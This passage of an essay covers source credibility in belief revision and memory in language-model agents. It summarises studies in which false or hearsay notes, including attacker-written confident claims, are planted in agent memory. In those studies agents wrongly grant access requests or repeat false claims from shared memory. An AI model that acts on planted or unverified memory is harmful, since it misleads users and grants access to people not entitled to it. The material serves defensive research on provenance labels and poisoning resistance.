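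Comparing R with E requires a common scale for two different things, and Ebrahimi takes the reliability values as given. The method also has no rule for setting the E of a newly accepted claim. More importantly, it uses the source to decide whether to accept a claim but does not record the source afterward. The updated set contains "the bridge is not open" without the miller's name, so a program that later learned the miller was lying could not tell which claims the miller had supplied.

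### Reliability, and a share for "unknown"

Rankings can't show how much two sources add to each other. Evidence theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976, uses numbers for this. It divides a total of 1 among the possible answers, but can assign part of it to "unknown" instead of any answer.

Shafer's method of discounting multiplies whatever a source supports by the source's reliability and moves the remainder to "unknown". If a source with a reliability of 0.6 asserts A, then A gets 0.6 and "unknown" gets 0.4. This differs from a credence of 0.6, which would give 0.4 to "not A". (The 0.6 is an estimate, so it is source credibility in the sense used here.)

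*On the use of evidence theory in belief base revision* (Ktari and Boujelben, 2020) sets out Dempster's rule for combining independent sources. The rule multiplies each share of belief from one source by each share from the other and assigns the product to what the two shares have in common. If two sources with a reliability of 0.6 both assert A, each leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Combining them leaves 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 uncommitted, so A gets 0.84.

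If the second source denies A, the products are:

| | Second source: not A (0.6) | Second source: unknown (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First source: A (0.6) | Contradiction, 0.36 | A, 0.24 |
| First source: unknown (0.4) | Not A, 0.24 | Unknown, 0.16 |

Dempster's rule discards the 0.36 and divides the other figures by the 0.64 that remains. A and "not A" each get 0.375, and "unknown" gets 0.25.

If both sources had a reliability of 0.9, the rule would discard 0.81 and leave only about 0.05 on "unknown". A contradiction that large is a strong sign that at least one rating is too high, but the result doesn't show it.

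The traveller's neighbours fit this scheme. A source that reports the truth 60% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise affirms a true claim with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, like each neighbour. Splitting the "unknown" share equally turns 0.6 for A into 0.8. The same split gives 0.92 when two neighbours agree, slightly less than the 0.94 from Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the agreement is evidence that the neighbours weren't guessing, while Dempster's rule leaves their reliabilities unchanged.

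Ktari and Boujelben use evidence theory to decide which beliefs to keep after a conflict. They start from groups of old beliefs that are consistent with the new information and give each group an initial value based on its size, so a group containing four of five old beliefs gets 0.8. Their "credibility" does not depend on sources, and a claim from an unreliable source counts as much towards a group's size as one from an expert.

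### What 0.84 leaves out

A share of 0.84 for A could come from two agreeing sources with a reliability of 0.6, or from one source with a reliability of 0.84. The two cases respond differently to some kinds of news:

| What the program learns | Share for A with one source at 0.84 | Share for A with two sources at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Another independent source, at 0.6, denies A | 0.68 | 0.68 |
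| One source for A was guessing | 0 | 0.60 |
| One source for A copied the other | Not applicable | 0.60 |

The second row shows that a program can take in new independent evidence without knowing the origin of the 0.84, but it needs the origin when it learns something about evidence it has already counted. If it has recorded that a source with a reliability of 0.6 contributed, it can undo the contribution by dividing the 0.16 on "unknown" by 0.4, which returns "unknown" to 0.4 and A to 0.6. It can't determine from the 0.84 alone whether there is anything to divide out, or by how much.

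A separate source score would not fill this gap, because, like a letter in the Admiralty Code, it doesn't name the source.

### What the record costs

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, describes a pattern in which Harman argues that one of two methods must be the rational one because the other is too hard. This kind of argument depends on who or what uses the method, since a person can't remember where thousands of beliefs came from, but a database can easily store a source's name beside each claim.

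Gärdenfors's point about rarity still applies, because most records will never be used. Suppose a database holds 10,000 claims, 200 from each of 50 sources, and one source may turn out to be a fabricator. If the database records the source of each claim, someone has to check only 200 claims instead of 10,000. If checking a claim takes 100 times as long as recording its source, keeping records saves time on average when the chance of finding a fabricator is above about 1%. The case for keeping such records was much stronger for Curveball, whose almost 100 reports had influenced judgements about other weapons.

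Recording how the program derived its conclusions can take far more storage than recording sources. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims, and each follows from either of two separate entries. SNePS could need 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, origin sets. Doyle's system would need only 21 reasons, two for each claim and one for the conclusion. But it would have to trace the reasons back step by step to find the entries behind the conclusion, which Shapiro says can be slow, and the chains may contain loops. Origin sets give the entries immediately but leave out the intermediate steps, so they are less useful for explaining a conclusion to a user.

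Doyle also separated recording reasons from acting on them. With Michael Wellman, he designed a system that uses its stored reasons to revise beliefs only when this seems worthwhile. Such a system can keep a belief that has lost its original support, as Harman recommended, and still look up that support when someone questions the belief. To detect copied reports, the program would need to record where Ben heard about the bridge as well as that he reported it.

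## Memory in AI agents built on language models

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless a program around it saves something. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, therefore often have a separate store of notes. After a conversation, a language model condenses the transcript into short sentences such as "Alice is an administrator" and merges them with earlier notes. When a new request arrives, the program finds the notes closest to it in meaning and adds them to the text the model reads before answering. Condensing easily drops the origin of a claim, because the claim still makes sense without "a colleague mentioned that". SNePS stored a claim's source as a separate belief, but a condensed note may have no place for the source.

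*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a report on a working memory system, describes two errors in how the system merged notes. In the first, the system rebuilt each record from a fixed list of fields and deleted everything else, including the count of how much support a note had. In the second, it counted the same support twice whenever the model repeated an item's number. The system now compares the total support before and after each merge. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing each note's source type, author, date, evidence and history of changes, because a later check can otherwise examine only the wording.

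Asking a model where it learned something is an unreliable way to find the source. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on this and found almost perfect accuracy immediately, but after a delay the models did better on items that came from outside sources. People also lose track of sources over time, as the sleeper effect shows.

### BeliefBank, an early system that used fit

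In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored a language model's answers and corrected the ones that clashed. The model answered yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and each answer's weight was the model's confidence in it. The researchers also supplied 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, where each changed answer or broken rule added its weight to the penalty.

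Suppose the model answers that a poodle is a dog (0.9) and that a poodle has no tail (0.6), and the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. The penalty is 0.8 for keeping both answers, which breaks the rule, 0.9 for changing the first answer, and 0.6 for changing the second. The solver picks the smallest penalty, so it changes the second answer and concludes that a poodle has a tail.

The solver raised the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 72.5% to 96%, and the F1 score for accuracy from 0.69 to 0.86. Reminding the model of related answers before each new question brought F1 to 0.87. But the solver also reversed the correct answer "a rat is not a cat", because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules together outweighed a strong one. The researchers had written the rules and chosen questions to match them, so an agent with ordinary notes would not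 have this help.

BeliefBank uses confidence in a belief and its fit with other beliefs as separate inputs, but it doesn't score sources. All the answers come from one model, and the model's confidence in an answer is not a record of how often the model is right.

### How hearsay becomes fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how memory products store a casual remark. In the main test, somebody mentions that Alice has been promoted to "admin", a high level of access to a computer system, although her real level is "viewer". Two products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote the remark as a flat, dated fact in all five phrasings tested. A control that stored messages word for word kept the tentative phrasing. A third product, Zep, turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in none of 12 cases, but did so in 11 of 12 cases that began "rumor has it".

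The remark may be true when somebody makes it. Kwon also built conversations in which Alice was an admin at first but later lost the position. When the agent saw the correction, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the correction came in a conversation the agent never saw, the old note remained as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

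Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found the same loss with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user makes a claim, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same claim comes from a source that should not count as the user's word, such as an outside report. Seven models condensed the conversations into notes under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes presented the weaker source's claim as if it had the user's authority. The remaining combination avoided this only because it saved none of those claims.

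On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims from weaker sources, kept 8.2% with a sign of their limits and kept 17.8% without one. About two thirds of the claims they kept therefore had no such sign. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, the share without a sign rose to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when the instructions also asked for the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement by the user.

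### Wording against labels

Kwon then placed false notes about Alice directly in front of five models and varied only the wording. Each model acted as an agent that could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a human. The table shows the share of requests that three of the models wrongly granted:

| Wording of the false note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | 81% | 81% | 81% |
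| Claim attributed to a user | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| Claim attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests, which was the same for every model. Kwon concludes that the agents respond to how confident the wording is, not to the source. Attribution to a user made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrongly granted 47% of requests instead of 81%. Hearsay wordings such as "reportedly" misled almost every model. But GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, wrongly granted only about 5% of requests with such wordings, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

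A passive "unverified" label next to a confident note had mixed effects, although Kwon reports that agents ignore it. In one test, the rate of wrong grants stayed at 77% for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B but fell from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another, the label reduced the rate for all five models from 72% to between 28% and 52%. The wording "recorded but never verified", which is close to a label, almost eliminated wrong grants in the table above. The effect evidently depends on small differences in wording and set-up.

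Explicitly telling the agents not to trust the note stopped the wrong grants, but they then passed every request to a human, even when the note was correct. When Kwon added a second source, a staff directory that listed Alice's real level, the three models tested decided every request correctly. Kwon made sure the directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date.

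Zhan and colleagues compared naming the source in the note's text with storing it in a separate label. Seven models received a note and a task that needed it. The table shows how often they took the action when the original source did not permit it, and how often they took it when the user had permitted it:

| What the agent received | Acted without permission | Acted with permission |
|---|---|---|
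| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and a separate label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in the text and a separate label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made the agents less willing to act in both situations, much as Kwon's order to distrust the note did. The agents distinguished the two situations well only with the separate label, probably because each label stood for a definite set of permitted uses, whereas "unverified" does not specify which uses are permitted.

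Labels also worked in a complete system where a language model identified the message that supported each note and the program assigned the label based on the sender's role. Unpermitted actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and permitted actions went from 139 to 140.

These results support storing the source in its own field. However, the label records what a source may authorize, not how likely the source is to be right. A reliable calendar program can establish that Tuesday is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then. The researchers also decided in advance that a user's word would always permit an action and a tool's never would. A credibility label would need an estimate of how often each source is right, which can't be determined from the sender's role.

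### When a reliability score improves memory

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory called Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates it with Bayes' rule. Each report has a reliability r, the probability of receiving that report if its claim is true. The obvious alternative is to keep only the latest entry.

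Suppose a memory contains three reports that Alice works at Acme, followed by one that she works at Birch, and these are the only two possibilities. If every report has an r of 0.8, each multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds favour Acme by 4 × 4 × 4 / 4 = 16 to 1. If Alice has changed jobs, the latest report is right and the odds favour the wrong employer. Suppose instead that the three old reports were vague, with an r of 0.6, and the new one is firm, with an r of 0.95. The old reports then favour Acme by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, and the new one favours Birch by 19 to 1, so the probability of Birch is about 0.85.

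Singh first ran a simulation without a language model, in which each method had to identify the current value from a series of conflicting reports. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Reliability of the reports | Bayesian update | Latest entry |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every report | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| Different, and known to the program | 100 | 74.3 |

The source score is useful only if it differs between sources. The simulation gave the program each source's true reliability, so it shows how much an ideal source score could add. A score estimated in practice may add less.

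Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in ordinary language, and a language model estimated each claim's reliability from its phrasing, with "maybe" lowering the estimate and "confirmed" raising it. In the four kinds of scenario where confident statements tended to be true, the Bayesian memory scored 100, compared with 67 for taking the latest entry and 90 for a language model that read all the statements. In the fifth kind, where the true statement was hesitant and the false one confident, the Bayesian memory scored 0 and taking the latest entry scored 42. By these scores, the Bayesian memory does better than taking the latest entry if fewer than about 44% of cases are of the fifth kind, and better than the language model if fewer than about 38% are, but nobody has measured the real share.

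The estimate in this test is not source credibility, because it measures how sure a speaker sounds. An attacker can easily write confidently, and Singh's program gave confidently phrased false claims an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore caps the estimate with a second score for the channel that the claim came through:

r = the smaller of the channel's score and the wording's score

With a channel score of 0.2, 50 false reports failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. Without the cap, the false reports always succeeded. But the cap works partly by making reports from a doubtful channel count against their own content, which is questionable. If there are two possible values, a report with an r of 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In the terms of Collins and colleagues, the program treats the channel as anti-reliable. This also affects true reports. When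 Singh sent correct updates through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Shafer's discounting would avoid this, but 50 weak reports could then add up to strong evidence if the program treated them as independent.

The cap also fails if a trusted tool passes on the attacker's claim, because the claim then gets the tool's high score. To prevent this, the program would have to trace each claim back to its original source. Singh describes this tracing but did not build it.

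The Bayesian update showed no clear gain on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations used to test memory. On 385 questions, it scored 36.8 for word overlap with the correct answer, against 36.3 for the latest entry. When a language model graded the answers, the latest entry scored higher, 72.5 to 69.6. Singh's explanation is that these conversations seldom contain contradictory claims from sources of different quality. The large gains therefore come from tests designed to contain such claims.

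### "Confidence" and "consistency" as two scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, come closer to the proposal for two scores, at least in name. Their program decides whether an agent should use the notes it has retrieved. It starts from three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the question and the closest note.
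- "Reliability" is the average similarity among the relevant notes, multiplied by (1 − the share of pairs that conflict)². If there are fewer than two relevant notes, it is 0.5.
- Risk depends on the topic, and is high for medicine, law and finance.

The program turns relevance, reliability and the opposite of risk into vectors of 16 numbers and combines them into one vector. "Confidence" is the length of the combined vector, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Consistency" is the cosine of the angle between the combined vector and the relevance vector, so it is close to 1 when they point in almost the same direction.

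None of these numbers measures source credibility. "Reliability" measures agreement among notes, so it is a rough measure of coherence. Two notes that repeat the same error with a similarity of 0.9 and no conflict get a reliability of 0.9, while a single note from an excellent source gets 0.5. "Confidence" mixes this agreement with relevance and risk, so it isn't a measure of fit. "Consistency" measures how closely the combined result resembles relevance, not whether the notes are consistent with one another.

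The two scores are also hard to tell apart in practice. Their correlation was 0.902, and the program merges them before it acts:

final score = confidence × (0.3 + 0.7 × consistency)

Consistency averaged 0.950 when the program decided correctly and 0.946 when it did not. The bracket is therefore about 0.965 for correct decisions and 0.962 for incorrect ones, which barely changes the final score. A person inspecting the scores would learn little from a difference that small, though Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores are still useful because people can inspect each one.

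The test used questions for which the notes contained both a correct answer and a common misconception. Google's Gemma 4 gave false answers 53.0% of the time with all the notes and 23.3% with the program, which is about the same as its 23.0% with no notes. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rates were 4.3% with all the notes and 4.7% with the program. The clearest gain was on high-risk topics, where false answers fell to zero with both models, largely because the program declined to use the notes.

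### Repetition in place of independent sources

When an agent does receive the names of its sources, the model still has to weigh them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and asked which value was right. Most of the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Dai and colleagues, in which the political bias of news outlets strongly influenced which articles models cited.

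Repetition could reverse the preference for a government source. The researchers measured how far the probability of the answers moved when the social media side gained extra support:

| Extra support for the social media claim | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A second user, with the table printed again | 34 |
| The same user, with the table printed again | 30 |
| A second user, named above a single copy of the table | 6 |

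Under Bayes' rule, a post from a second independent user should count for more than a repeat of the first user's post. The models instead responded mainly to repeated text, so they counted the same evidence twice. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but often not enough. Training a small model further and prompting it to consider credibility removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition. The test did not let models write out their reasoning and used models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer models that reason before answering may do better.

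The problem grows when several agents share one memory, because an agent can read a note, restate it and save it again. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested different rules for admitting claims to a memory shared by a team of six agents. Once the memory contained a false claim and no competing true one, models answering from it repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests. This held for Claude Opus 5 and three smaller models.

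Rules that ignored copies and required two independent sources rejected 69% to 88% of the false claims, but also 87% to 95% of the true ones, because true claims often had only one source. A rule that admitted new claims only from source types marked as authoritative worked better. With this rule, models repeated false claims in 6% to 9% of tests and answered correctly in 58% to 65%. But the correct answers came from scenarios that supplied an authoritative source. The rule scored 90% in two groups of these scenarios and 0% in a group that mixed background facts with later reports.

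Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, designed a system called CAMA that keeps three quantities apart until the last step. It sorts the retrieved notes into groups that seem to share an origin, and then calculates

score of an answer = sum over groups of (reliability × presence × support)

In CAMA, support is how strongly a group's notes favour an answer, averaged so that extra copies add nothing. Presence is how clearly the retrieved notes represent the group. Reliability depends on the writer's past record, the type of source and whether the writer observed the fact directly. Suppose three notes copied from one web page say that a shop is open, and one direct observation says that it is closed. A vote would favour "open" by 3 to 1. If the copied notes have a reliability of 0.5, the direct observation has 0.9, and both groups have full presence and support, CAMA gives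 0.5 to "open" and 0.9 to "closed".

In one test where copies outnumbered the notes that supported the right answer, CAMA found that answer 71.2% of the time, compared with 33.5% for a majority vote and 48.2% for CAMA without the grouping step. The researchers had made the copies themselves and recorded the links between them. Real notes often lack such links. The researchers also removed five parts of the system one at a time, but the reliability score was not one of them. The results therefore support counting independent sources, but do not show how much the reliability score adds.

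### Conflicts that no score can settle

Sometimes an agent cannot tell which source to trust. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, wrote 541 cases in which a user's notes conflict and the request doesn't provide enough information to choose between them. In 227 of these, the conflict is between sources, such as a written insurance policy that requires one procedure and a phone call in which somebody described an exception. An agent that ranks sources in a fixed order will always pick one, although it may be better to ask the insurer to confirm the exception in writing.

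The five models tested were better at detecting a conflict than at asking the question that would settle it. But the agents' memory often didn't contain the full conflict. Of four memory systems that condensed the users' conversations, Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If a system saves a phone call but drops the written policy that conflicts with it, the remaining note contradicts nothing, and even an accurate score for its source won't reveal that another source disagreed.
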